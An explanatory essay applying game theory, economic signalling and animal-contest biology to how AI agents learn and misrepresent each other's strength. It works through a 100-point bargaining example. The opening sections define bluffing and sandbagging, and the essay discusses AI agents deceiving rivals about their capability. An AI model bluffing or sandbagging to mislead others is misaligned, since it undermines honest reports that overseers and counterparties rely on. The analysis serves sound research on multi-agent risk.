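# How AI agents signal, test and misrepresent their capabilities to each other

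## Why agents need to know each other's strength, and why they may lie about it

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little human supervision. Companies, governments and private people use such agents to trade, negotiate and write software. Agents acting for different owners will sometimes seek the same thing, such as a contract, computing time or control of a server. They can divide it by agreement or fight over it. A "fight" here means any contest that uses up resources on both sides, from a price war to a cyberattack. An agent's prospects in a fight depend on its rival's strength, and so does the settlement it should accept. Each agent therefore gains by learning the other's strength, and may gain by misrepresenting its own.

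Long before anyone built AI agents, economists studied this problem in sellers of used cars, political scientists in states close to war, and biologists in animals fighting over territory. Much of what follows comes from their work.

### The basic terms

Capability, or strength, is what an agent could achieve in a contest if it tried its hardest. Resolve is how much it is willing to sacrifice to get its way. An agent can have one without the other. For example, a rich firm may be able to outlast a small competitor in a price war but not think the market is worth the losses. Both are often private information, meaning that one side knows them and the other cannot observe them directly.

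A signal is an act or trait whose function is to change what another agent believes. Defining signals by function lets us discuss deception without first deciding what a machine intends. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), takes this approach from research on animals. It defines a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's own and acts reasonably given that belief, and if this response benefits, or could benefit, the sender.

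Some signals are much harder to fake than others. Cheap talk is a claim that takes no effort to make and that nobody can check. An index, such as the solution to a hard problem, is a signal that an agent cannot produce without having the quality it signals. Costly signals fall between the two, and are credible because a weak sender would lose more by faking one than it would gain. An outcome is "separating" if strong and weak agents behave differently, so an observer can tell them apart, and "pooling" if they behave alike, so the observer learns nothing. Bluffing is making oneself appear stronger than one is, and sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability to appear weaker.

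### Why rational parties should settle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why two sides would go to war when both know beforehand that they will suffer losses. They could instead agree now on whatever division of territory the war would bring about, and avoid those losses. Even if each side expects to gain more from war than it loses, some settlement would leave both better off still.

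In Fearon's example, two parties bargain over $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and that each has an even chance of winning. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both. In general, let *p* be the chance that A wins, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the costs to A and B as shares of the prize. Any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> is better for both sides than fighting, provided neither likes gambling for its own sake. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs, and the range exists even when one side is much stronger.

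Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. Fearon thinks this is rarely why parties fight, since they can add side payments or draw lots. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a version of the lottery from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries that agree on each side's odds of winning a war could run a war simulator they both trust and give the whole territory to the simulated winner. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a real war, without the losses from fighting.

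Fearon finds the two remaining explanations convincing. The first is a commitment problem. The parties may understand each other perfectly and still be unable to rely on a deal, for instance because one of them will soon become much stronger and then demand new terms. The second is that the parties have private information about their capability or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it.

### A dispute over 100 points

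A small example shows how private information produces a fight. A and B dispute a prize of 100 points, and each loses 10 points if they fight. B is either strong, with a 70% chance of winning a fight, or weak, with a 30% chance. Only B knows which. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. A can offer B either 70 points, which is fair given a strong B's odds of winning, or 30, which is fair given a weak B's.

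| | B is strong | B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a fight to B | 70 − 10 = 60 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Value of a fight to A | 30 − 10 = 20 | 70 − 10 = 60 |
| A offers 70 | B accepts, A keeps 30 | B accepts, A keeps 30 |
| A offers 30 | B fights, A gets 20 on average | B accepts, A keeps 70 |

If A knew B's strength, it would offer 70 points to a strong B and 30 to a weak one, and there would be no fight. Suppose A thinks B is strong with probability *q*. The high offer leaves A with 30 points for certain. The low offer leaves A with 20 if B is strong and 70 if B is weak, an average of 70 − 50*q*. That average is above 30 when *q* is below 0.8, so A makes the low offer unless it is at least 80 per cent sure that B is strong.

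If B is equally likely to be strong or weak, the low offer is worth 45 points to A on average, and the high offer is worth 30. A therefore makes the low offer, which a strong B rejects, so half of all disputes end in a fight. These fights leave A with 20 points and B with 60 on average, so a settlement at 30 and 70 would have left both 10 points better off. B was not wrong to fight, and A was not wrong to make the low offer, since it couldn't tell that B was strong.

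Limiting A to two offers simplifies the sums, but fights would still happen if A could name any figure. A would then offer either 60, just enough to satisfy a strong B, or 20, just enough to satisfy a weak one. A would do better with the low offer whenever *q* was below two thirds, so even odds would still mean a fight half the time. Raising A's cost of fighting makes A more careful, but in the original game that cost would have to rise from 10 to 40 before A stopped risking a fight at even odds. Fearon proves a similar general result for a model in which A makes a demand without knowing B's costs. If A's own costs are small enough, A's best demand always carries some risk of war.

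In the example, B's cost of fighting reflects its resolve. A strong B with a cost of 45 instead of 10 would value a fight at only 25 and accept an offer of 30. A B of middling strength, with an even chance of winning and a cost of 10, would value the fight at 40 and refuse. So A can infer from a refusal that B values fighting at more than 30, but not whether this is because B is strong or because it is willing to take losses.

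### Why B's word does not help

A learns nothing by asking B how strong it is, because both a strong B and a weak B would say "I am strong". A strong B would say so because a settlement at 70 is better for it than a fight worth 60. A weak B would say so because it would get 70 instead of 30 if A believed the claim and offered 70. If A didn't believe it, the weak B would still be offered 30, as it would have been if it had kept quiet, so it loses nothing by lying. At even odds, A therefore goes on offering 30. Fearon proves a matching result for his own model, that unless A picks its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had stayed silent.

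Fearon illustrates this with the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning was true, but Russia would have given the same one if it had meant to back down. The German secretary of state had discounted such warnings three days earlier, writing that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

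Talk can be informative even when the two sides' interests differ somewhat. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on the sender's report, where the two want somewhat different actions. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only the range in which the number lies, and the report tells the receiver more when their interests are closer. Identical interests allow full honesty, while talk benefits neither side in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss (lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, 2024).

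Both sides lose by fighting, so the 100-point dispute is not zero-sum. Talk still fails there, because a strong B and a weak B both want the higher offer from A. A weak B would therefore want to make any purely verbal claim that a strong B would. Words can carry information when the two kinds of B want different responses from A, or when the same parties meet often enough for reputation to matter.

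The outcome also depends on A being unable to check what B says. In a second family of economic models, the sender may stay silent but cannot lie, because the receiver can verify whatever the sender discloses. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) describes these models and cheap talk as two ends of a continuum. With checkable evidence, a strong B in the example would prove its strength and take the 70, so A would read silence as weakness.

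Yet a strong party may have reasons to hide evidence of its strength. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example close to the 100-point game. One country does not know whether the other's army is weak or strong. The other could admit inspectors, but they would also discover its army's weak point, which the first country could then attack. If admitting them would leave a strong country worse off, it keeps them out, and the two go to war if its rival initially thought it was unlikely to be strong. According to Fearon, a state may also conceal evidence to keep the advantage of a first strike or to avoid looking like the aggressor.

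### When both sides expect to win

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. This idea is called mutual optimism, and the 100-point dispute shows how much of it rules out a settlement. Suppose A thinks it will win with probability *a*, and B thinks it will win with probability *b*. A will accept no less than 100*a* − 10 points, and B no less than 100*b* − 10. Both demands fit into 100 points only if *a* + *b* is at most 1.2. When the parties agree about the odds, their estimates add up to 1, and the costs of fighting let the sum exceed that by up to 0.2 before settlement becomes impossible. If each side puts its own chance at 0.65, each demands at least 55 points, and no division satisfies both.

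A settlement is impossible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.2. At or below 1.2, a settlement is possible but not certain. When A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, A puts its own chance of winning at 0.5, while a strong B puts its chance at 0.7. These add up to exactly 1.2, so a split of 40 and 60 would just satisfy both. But A still prefers to gamble on the low offer until *q*, the probability that B is strong, reaches 0.8, when the two estimates add up to only 1.08. Fearon also objects more broadly that war doesn't require the disagreement Blainey describes, since two states can agree completely about who would win and still fight because one has misjudged how much the other is willing to suffer.

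Rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of their relative strength, so a real disagreement must come from something that one knows and the other does not. But each should realise this and treat a rival's confidence as evidence against its own optimism. Some critics have therefore concluded that mutual optimism makes no sense as an explanation of war between rational states. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation for War*, reply that the critics have left out the mechanism. One mechanism they supply is a trade-off between risk and return. A tougher demand brings more if the other side gives in, but makes the other side more likely to fight. A faces this choice in the 100-point game, and may risk a fight because it is unsure about B, even if it does not overrate itself.

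The war of 1904 between Russia and Japan is Fearon's main example of a disagreement about strength. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100%. Japan had better information because its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved an army that outsiders had hardly seen fight. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia was confident of its position and made no real concessions. The Japanese could not correct Russia's overconfidence by announcing how good their army was, since the Russians had no reason to believe them. Explaining how they meant to win might have persuaded the Russians, but it would have made the plan less likely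 to work.

In theory, private information about capability can cause wars, but how often it does is much less certain. If it were a common cause, leaders in a crisis should sometimes conclude from a rival's refusal to back down that the rival is militarily stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this, although leaders often revise their views of a rival's willingness to fight. He suspected that the difficulty of judging a complicated military situation may explain more disagreements about power than private information does. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Similarly, the 100-point game predicts that half the disputes at even odds will end in a fight, but A cannot tell beforehand which ones.

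### From states to AI agents

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, applied these questions to AI. Clifton's 2020 agenda used Fearon's list of causes as a starting point for studying conflict between advanced AI systems. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) asked why highly intelligent agents would end up with an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative, and argued that intelligence alone might not prevent it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) count unequal information among seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail. They write that general progress in AI may not solve the problem by default, because bargaining breaks down over incentives and not over a lack of skill. The 100-point game supports this,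 since A already calculates without error and a cleverer A with the same information would make the same offer.

AI agents differ from states and animals in ways that affect how others learn their strength. Anyone who holds an agent's files can copy it, which Hammond and colleagues call a fundamental fact about software. An agent's strength may therefore depend on how many copies its owner can afford to run, which a rival cannot learn by watching one copy. Agents may also be easier to inspect than a state's military command. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect that computer systems could become much better than humans at making their internal workings understandable to each other, though in 2023 they considered the extreme transparency in their model out of reach for existing systems.

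However, an agent that can modify itself or build a successor, two possibilities that Clifton stresses, may be much stronger next month than a test shows it to be today. Any measurement of its strength therefore goes out of date. The prospect of upgrades also brings back the commitment problem, since a rival may prefer to fight now rather than bargain later with a stronger agent.

Humans have evolved ways of showing what they intend, such as visible anger, that are hard to fake and that others have learned to take seriously. Clifton also points out that AI agents lack these signals, which puts them at a disadvantage. A language model can write a furious message as easily for a weak agent as for a strong one, so a furious message from B is no better evidence to A than B's bare claim to be strong.

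## Signals backed by cost: what the handicap principle gets right and wrong

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) models signals that cost weak senders more than strong ones, unlike a furious message. The model is about job applicants, but it also shows when a costly display would prevent the fight in the 100-point dispute.

### Spence's model of education

Employers in Spence's model can see how much education each applicant has, but not how able each one is. Education takes effort, money and time, and able people need less of all three to reach a given level. Spence also assumed that education adds nothing to a worker's productivity. This is unrealistic, but it isolates the signal, because people in the model then study only to stand out to employers.

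Suppose employers expect people whose education reaches a certain threshold to be able, and so pay them a high wage and everyone else a low one. Studying less than the threshold doesn't raise an applicant's wage, and studying more doesn't raise it further, so each applicant either studies exactly that much or not at all. If the threshold is high enough to deter the less able but low enough that the able still find the higher wage worth the effort, only the able reach it. In this separating outcome, employers find that educated workers are able and uneducated ones are not, as they expected, so nobody has a reason to change.

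The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) explains that in Spence's model, many different education thresholds can separate able workers from less able ones. The lowest threshold that still keeps out the less able is best for society, because any education beyond it is wasted. In another outcome, called pooling, nobody studies. Employers who think education doesn't indicate ability pay everyone the average wage, so nobody gains by studying and employers never see anything to change their minds. Spence also noted that employers could expect different amounts of education from equally able men and women, and each group would then have to meet the expectation set for it. A costly signal therefore works only if the receiver already believes it indicates ability.

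### What B would have to pay

Suppose that before A makes its offer in the 100-point dispute, B can make a display that is useless in itself, and that A takes the display as proof of strength. A strong B then gets a settlement of 70 instead of a fight worth 60, a gain of 10. A weak B gets 70 instead of 30, a gain of 40. The display separates the two if a strong B loses no more than 10 points by making it and a weak B would lose at least 40, so a weak B must lose at least four times as much as a strong one for the same display.

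If the cost rises in proportion to the size of the display, the sizes that work are easy to find:

| Cost per unit to a weak B | Cost per unit to a strong B | Smallest size that deters a weak B | Largest size a strong B will pay for | Sizes that separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 to 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 only |
| 3 | 1 | 13.3 | 10 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 10 | none |

In general, let *g*<sub>S</sub> and *g*<sub>W</sub> be what a strong and a weak sender gain if the receiver believes they are strong, and let *k*<sub>S</sub> and *k*<sub>W</sub> be their costs per unit of display. A display of size *s* separates them if *g*<sub>W</sub>/*k*<sub>W</sub> ≤ *s* ≤ *g*<sub>S</sub>/*k*<sub>S</sub>, and such a size exists only if *k*<sub>W</sub>/*k*<sub>S</sub> is at least *g*<sub>W</sub>/*g*<sub>S</sub>. Spence's applicants all stand to gain the same rise in pay, so when costs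 are proportional to size, any difference in cost is enough to separate them. In the dispute, a weak B gains four times as much from a lie as a strong B gains from the truth, because a strong B can always fight instead and will probably win, so a cost difference that would separate job applicants may not separate rivals.

When a display separates strong Bs from weak ones, it saves a good deal by avoiding a fight. Suppose each unit of display takes 1 point from a strong B and 5 from a weak one. With a display of size 8, a strong B gets 62 points instead of 60, and a weak B still gets 30. If B is equally likely to be strong or weak, A averages 50 instead of 45. The display uses up 8 points, while the fight would have used up 20. At size 10, a strong B is back to 60 and only A gains.

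However, displays can make things worse. If A already thinks there is a 90% chance that B is strong, it offers every B 70 points and there is no fight to prevent. If A came to expect a display of size 8, a strong B would drop from 70 points to 62 and a weak B from 70 to 30, while A's average would rise only from 30 to 34.

The calculation also depends on limiting A to two offers. If A could offer any amount, it would offer a B it knew to be strong only 60 points, which is what fighting is worth to that B. A strong B would then gain nothing by convincing A of its strength, so it would not give up even one point to do so. B will therefore give up points for a display only if it can expect a share of the points saved by settling instead of fighting.

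### Zahavi's handicap and Grafen's model

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a different link between cost and honesty to explain traits such as the peacock's train, which seem to make their owners' lives harder. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace how the idea developed. Zahavi compared such displays to handicaps in sport, and argued that females and rivals can trust them because they put the male's survival at risk. He reasoned that a display without that cost would be easy to fake, so others would eventually ignore it. He later summarized the principle as "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly".

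After critics objected, Zahavi clarified that he meant signals had to be wasteful, or more burdensome than necessary. He suggested that they evolve through a separate process, "signal selection", which favours waste, while ordinary natural selection favours efficiency. In 1977 he added a second hypothesis, that males adjust their displays to their condition and to the burden they can bear, but most readers took it for another version of the first.

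The handicap principle was controversial until 1990, when the biologist Alan Grafen published a mathematical model of males displaying to females. In the model, each increase in display harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one, so honest displays can evolve. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right, and that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap". Biologists widely accepted this, and the handicap principle became their leading explanation of honest signals. Social scientists have since used it to explain religious rituals, monumental architecture and generosity.

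Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model supports Zahavi's 1977 hypothesis but not his 1975 one, for which they find no theoretical or empirical support. Like Spence's applicants, males in the model are honest because extra signalling costs a poor one more than a good one. Each male invests the amount that benefits him most given his condition, so he wastes nothing, and he displays despite the cost.

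In the 100-point dispute, suppose a display takes 10 points from every B that makes it. The display is wasteful, as Zahavi's principle requires, but a weak B that copies it still comes out 30 points ahead, so A learns nothing. Now suppose the display takes nothing from a strong B but would take 40 points from a weak B. A can then trust the display completely, even though no B wastes any points.

### Honest signals that cost nothing

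*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a broad class of models in which quality varies continuously. A signaller of quality *q* asks a receiver for an amount *z* of a resource, as a chick begs its parent for food. The receiver would like to give *ẑ*, the amount that suits the signaller's true quality. The signaller benefits from getting more, so something has to make exaggeration unattractive. The paper represents this with a trade-off function, *T*, and adds it to the signaller's benefit, *B*, to give its overall payoff, *B* + *T*.

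Honesty requires the signaller's payoff to be highest when it asks for exactly *ẑ*. At that point the payoff curve must be flat, and it must bend downwards on either side. Every trade-off function that meets these two conditions has the form

*T*(*q*, *z*) = *D*(*q*) − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

The term with *B*′, the slope of the benefit curve, cancels what the signaller would gain by asking for slightly more. The next term, in which *B*″ is the curvature and *ε* is any positive number, makes the honest request a maximum rather than a minimum. The first term, *D*(*q*), is what an honest signaller of quality *q* loses or gains, and it affects neither condition. It can be negative, which means that honest signalling has a cost, zero, or positive, in which case signalling benefits the signaller whatever the receiver does.

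A simple case shows why *D* drops out. If each unit of the resource is worth one point to the signaller and *ε* is 0.01, the signaller's payoff is *ẑ* + *D* − 0.01(*z* − *ẑ*)². A weak signaller that deserves 30 gets 30 + *D* if it asks for 30, and 14 + *D* if it asks for 70. Lying loses it 16 points whether *D* is −20, 0 or +20.

Other models multiply benefit by trade-off, as when a male must survive to breed. In these models, *D* also appears in the later terms, so the separation is less clean, but honest signals that are free or even beneficial still exist.

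These results depend on dropping two assumptions of earlier models, that a bigger signal always costs more and that the lowest-quality senders stay silent at no cost. Under both assumptions, honest signals do cost something, as Grafen found. Both are often reasonable for a dispute like B's, since silence is free and many displays cost more as they grow, so a strong B may have to bear some cost. But A should look at how much the signal would have cost a weak B, rather than at the cost B bore.

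Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry defended costly signalling theory in their 2014 paper *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*. They argued that the theory explains why honesty evolves at all, while physical limits on faking are one mechanism that produces it. They later modelled signals as a continuum from cost-free cues to costly handicaps. Számadó and colleagues agree that physical limits can keep signals honest. They also accept the continuum, but extend it to signals that benefit the sender.

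Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "costly signal". Economists mean a signal with a cost term in the model, while biologists usually mean one that is costly for honest senders. Both agree that lying has to be costly for the liar. The critics are right to reject Zahavi's stronger claim that waste by honest senders makes signals honest, because a display can be honest if it costs strong senders nothing and weak senders a lot.

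Evidence from animals supports the same conclusion. Számadó and colleagues cite studies finding that the peacock's train did not hinder movement and that males with longer trains took off faster. Chicks' begging calls also turned out to use much less energy than biologists had often assumed.

Signal costs are hard to manipulate in animals, so Számadó, Samu and Takács manipulated them in an experiment with 196 students in Budapest (*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, 2022). In each round, a sender of high or low quality chose one of two symbols, and a receiver who saw only the symbol decided whether to hand over a resource. Every sender wanted the resource, which was worth 1,200 forints. Receivers earned the same amount for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing it to a low-quality one.

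The experimenters had high-quality senders either pay 100 forints for the stronger symbol, get it free, or receive 100 forints for using it. Separately, they varied how much more the stronger symbol cost than the weaker one: nothing for anybody, 1,500 forints for everybody, or 1,500 for low-quality senders and 200 for high-quality ones. Under the last arrangement 71% of signals were honest, compared with 56% when everybody faced the extra 1,500 forints and 49% when nobody faced an extra price. The price high-quality senders paid for the stronger symbol had no significant effect on honesty, which stayed between 57% and 60%.

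The experiment gives stronger evidence that the price difference matters than that the payment doesn't matter, because a payment of 100 forints is small next to a prize of 1,200. It also shows that real players can be far from a clean separation, since receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time even when the price difference favoured honesty.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

So far B has given something up at the time of its display, but it could instead arrange a penalty that it suffers only if it backs down. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) draws this distinction for states. A state sinks costs when it spends something it cannot get back whatever happens next, for instance by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it raises the penalty for backing down, typically by making a public threat that voters would punish its leader for abandoning. In Fearon's model,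 leaders who send either signal never back down when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

Tied hands are a signal that carries no cost for honest senders. Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a state never incurs the penalty for breaking its threat if it means to carry it out, whereas sunk costs fall on honest and dishonest states alike. A determined state can therefore commit itself as strongly as it likes, so a weak commitment suggests that it is not determined.

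Tying its hands lets an agent show resolve, but not strength. Suppose B publicly puts down a deposit of 15 points, which it loses if it settles for less than 70. A strong B would have refused an offer of 30 anyway, so it loses nothing by making the deposit. A weak B that has made the deposit and is offered 30 would end up with 15 points if it accepted and 20 if it fought, so it fights. The deposit makes the threat to fight genuine for both kinds of B, but A still doesn't know which kind it faces.

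If A gave in to every deposit, a weak B would make one too, collect its 70 points and never incur a penalty. To deter a weak B, A would have to answer more than four in five deposits with the low offer, and each low offer would start a fight. This is the extra risk of war in Fearon's result, and it makes a deposit a poor way to show strength.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) points out that Fearon's two types of costly signal differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these differences gives four types.

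| | Cost is the same whatever the sender does later | Cost depends on whether the sender follows through |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Sender pays later | Instalment costs | Tied hands |

The running costs of a military base abroad are instalment costs. Reducible costs are ones the sender has already paid but can offset by following through. For example, a state that builds bomb shelters makes a later war less costly for itself, which makes its threat to fight more believable.

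*Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the four types to AI. A company that publicly promises to test its models ties its hands, and a government that builds large testing facilities sinks costs. Tracking how data centres use AI chips is an instalment cost, and investing in models that are easier to interpret is a reducible one. Companies and governments can use these signals to show what they intend to do, but the signals are much less useful for showing how capable an AI system is.

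Surveys suggest that people do take costs into account. Quek told 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over territory, and asked how likely it was to carry out the threat. A high cost made the threat more credible for all four types of cost, while a low cost did so only when it was reducible. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found that sunk costs and tied hands both affected how members of Israel's parliament and the public judged a leader's resolve.

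But judging a written scenario is easier than acting on a signal. Quek also describes his earlier experiment with a signalling game, in which senders with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but receivers were equally likely to give in with or without the signal. The historical evidence is also thin. Marc Trachtenberg, whose work Quek cites, studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that fear of punishment by voters played a crucial role in any of them.

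### Burning compute

For an AI agent, the most obvious handicap would be to waste computing power, or compute. Suppose B runs 10 points' worth of useless calculations where A can see them. If compute costs everyone the same, a weak B can run them too, and it comes out 30 points ahead if A is impressed. A display worth 40 points would deter a weak B, but a strong B would not spend more than 10. A learns only that B had the compute and was willing to use it up, not that B is skilled, since a rich owner can buy as much compute for a mediocre agent as for an excellent one.

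Burning compute can still be informative when compute is a large part of an agent's strength, as in a contest that depends on how many copies each side can run. An agent with spare compute gives up machines that would have stood idle, while an agent with little gives up machines it needs for the contest. The weak agent therefore loses more from the same display, though in the 100-point dispute its loss would have to be at least four times as large for the display to be informative. The display also uses up some of the strength it is meant to show.

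Tying hands with a public threat works only if somebody can punish the agent for backing down. An agent that can start again under a new name has little reputation to lose, so it would need something like a deposit held by a third party. Even then, as with B's deposit of 15 points, A would learn about the agent's resolve but not its strength.

To show skill, an agent needs a display that skilled agents can produce with fewer resources, such as solving hard problems. Suppose each attempt at a problem uses one point of compute, and a strong agent almost always succeeds while a weak one succeeds once in five attempts. Each solution then takes a strong agent about 1 point and a weak agent about 5 on average, as in the first row of the table of costs. Between eight and ten solved problems would separate the two, provided that skill at these problems goes with strength in the contest. If the weak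 agent succeeded once in three attempts, no number of problems would work. If it could never succeed, a single solution would be enough, however little compute the strong agent used.

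## Learning a rival's strength through a contest

An agent that solves hard problems shows how good it is at those problems, but a rival still has to guess how the two of them compare. A limited contest, such as a sparring match or a short price war, tests them directly against each other. Both learn from the result, and they learn more the less the outcome depends on luck.

### What one result reveals

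Economists describe the role of luck with a contest success function, a formula that turns two sides' abilities into their chances of winning. In a common version, an agent's chance is

1 / (1 + (rival's ability / own ability)<sup>*d*</sup>)

If *d* is 0, each side has an even chance of winning regardless of ability. The higher *d* is, the more likely the abler side is to win.

| Own ability compared with the rival's | *d* = 1 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 4 |
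|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 52% | 55% | 59% |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 2 times | 67% | 80% | 94% |

The same formula shows how much to infer from a result. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be twice as able as A or half as able. If B wins one contest, A should become 67% sure that B is more able if *d* is 1, and 94% sure if *d* is 4. With *d* at 1, B would have to win four contests in a row for A to be 94% sure.

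An agent can have a high chance of winning without being much more able than its rival. In the 100-point dispute, a strong B wins a fight 70% of the time. B would be 2.3 times as able as A if *d* were 1, but only 24% more able if *d* were 4.

A small contest can prevent most of the fights in that dispute. Suppose that before A makes its offer, the two sides hold a contest that a strong B wins 90% of the time and a weak B wins 10% of the time. A initially thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak. If B wins, A becomes 90% sure that B is strong, which is above the 80% threshold for offering 70 points, so A offers 70. If B loses, A offers 30. Only a strong B that loses the contest now fights, so fights fall from half of all disputes to one in twenty. A's average rises from 45 points to 47.5, and a strong B's rises from 60 to 69. A weak B's average rises from 30 to 34 because it sometimes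 wins the contest and gets the higher offer.

The contest is worthwhile for each side if it takes fewer points from that side than the side gains, which for A is 2.5. It doesn't have to take fewer points from a strong B than from a weak one, as a wasteful display of strength would. But ability has to affect the result enough to change A's offer. If a strong B won the small contest only 70% of the time and a weak B 30%, as in the fight itself, A would be only 70% sure that B was strong after seeing it win once, and would still offer 30.

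### When animals give up

Most of what we know about limited contests comes from animals. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, credit the biologist Geoff Parker with the idea that animals use these contests to assess each other. Parker argued in 1974 that the less dangerous part of a fight, such as pushing with antlers, evolved to show who would win a more dangerous one. Dangerous fights would then break out mainly between rivals too evenly matched for the safer contest to show who would win. Biologists call an animal's ability to win an all-out fight its resource holding potential (RHP), which corresponds to what we have called capability.

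Four models give different explanations for why the loser of a contest gives up. In the war of attrition, each animal persists until it reaches its own cost limit, without learning anything about its rival. Weaker animals have lower limits, so they give up first. The energetic war of attrition works the same way, but the cost is the energy an animal spends on its own displays. In the cumulative assessment model, the rival's actions also add to the cost, for instance by causing injuries. *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* (Massote, Palaoro and colleagues, 2025) classes all three as self-assessment, because the loser gives up when it reaches its own limit. In the sequential assessment model, the loser gives up when it judges that its rival is stronger, which is mutual assessment.

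Suppose an animal quits after 30 units of fatigue and injury, and its own efforts add 1 unit a minute. In a war of attrition, it lasts 30 minutes against any stronger rival. In the cumulative model, it lasts 15 minutes against a rival that adds another 1 unit a minute, and 10 minutes against one that adds 2. A stronger rival shortens the fight in the cumulative model even though the loser never compares its strength with its rival's.

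The winner of a war of attrition learns its rival's limit, while the loser learns only that the winner's limit was higher. Neither can be sure that the winner was stronger, because an animal's limit also depends on how much it wants the prize, as does a firm's in a price war. Leimar and McNamara describe an experiment with male speckled wood butterflies, which compete for sunlit patches of forest floor. Males that had recently met females near a patch persisted longer in contests over it.

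### Adding up noisy readings

In the sequential assessment model, which Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar published in 1983, each exchange of blows or displays gives both animals a rough estimate of the difference in their strength. Any one estimate may be wrong, but the errors tend to cancel out as the contest goes on. Leimar and McNamara compare the process to estimating an average from repeated samples.

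Suppose two contestants differ in strength by *D*, and each exchange gives a reading of that difference with a normally distributed error of standard deviation *σ*. After *n* independent exchanges, the error in the average reading has standard deviation *σ*/√*n*. The probability that the average identifies the wrong contestant as stronger is Φ(−*D*√*n*/*σ*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If *D* is half of *σ*, this probability is 31% after 1 exchange, 16% after 4 and 2% after 16.

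| True difference, as a share of the noise in one exchange | After 1 exchange | After 4 | After 16 | After 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 40% | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| Half | 31% | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Equal | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

When the difference in strength between two rivals is half as large, they need four times as many exchanges to be equally sure which is stronger. Contests should therefore last longer the more closely matched the rivals are.

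Animals don't fix the number of exchanges in advance. *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict* (Franz, van der Post and colleagues, 2011) simulates a version of the model in which each animal adds up its readings and gives up once the evidence that it is weaker passes a threshold. A higher threshold makes fights longer and more harmful, but the stronger side wins more of them. When the threshold could evolve, it rose with the value of the prize. *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (Parker and Rubenstein, 1981) likewise concludes that contests should be short when they are harmful relative to the value of the prize, when each round is informative and when the rivals are very unequal.

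For small prizes, a second strategy could also evolve in the simulation. Pairs took turns getting the prize and hardly fought. Turn-takers did worse than fighters in direct competition, but better than fighters when most of their group also took turns. Measuring a rival's strength is not always worthwhile if the same two parties will meet again over something minor.

The sequential model also helps explain why many contests escalate in stages. Red deer stags roar at each other, then walk side by side, and only then lock antlers. According to Leimar and McNamara, a later version of the model predicts that rivals start with displays that take little effort or risk but are less informative, and move to more demanding and informative behaviour only if they still seem closely matched. Fights between males of a cichlid fish, *Nannacara anomala*, broadly fitted this prediction. Other species show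 no clear stages, and critics doubt that animals always get information about the difference between them. A fighting animal may learn more about its own condition than about its rival's, or the reverse, and Leimar and McNamara write that game theorists have not yet modelled this.

### Why older studies misread their data

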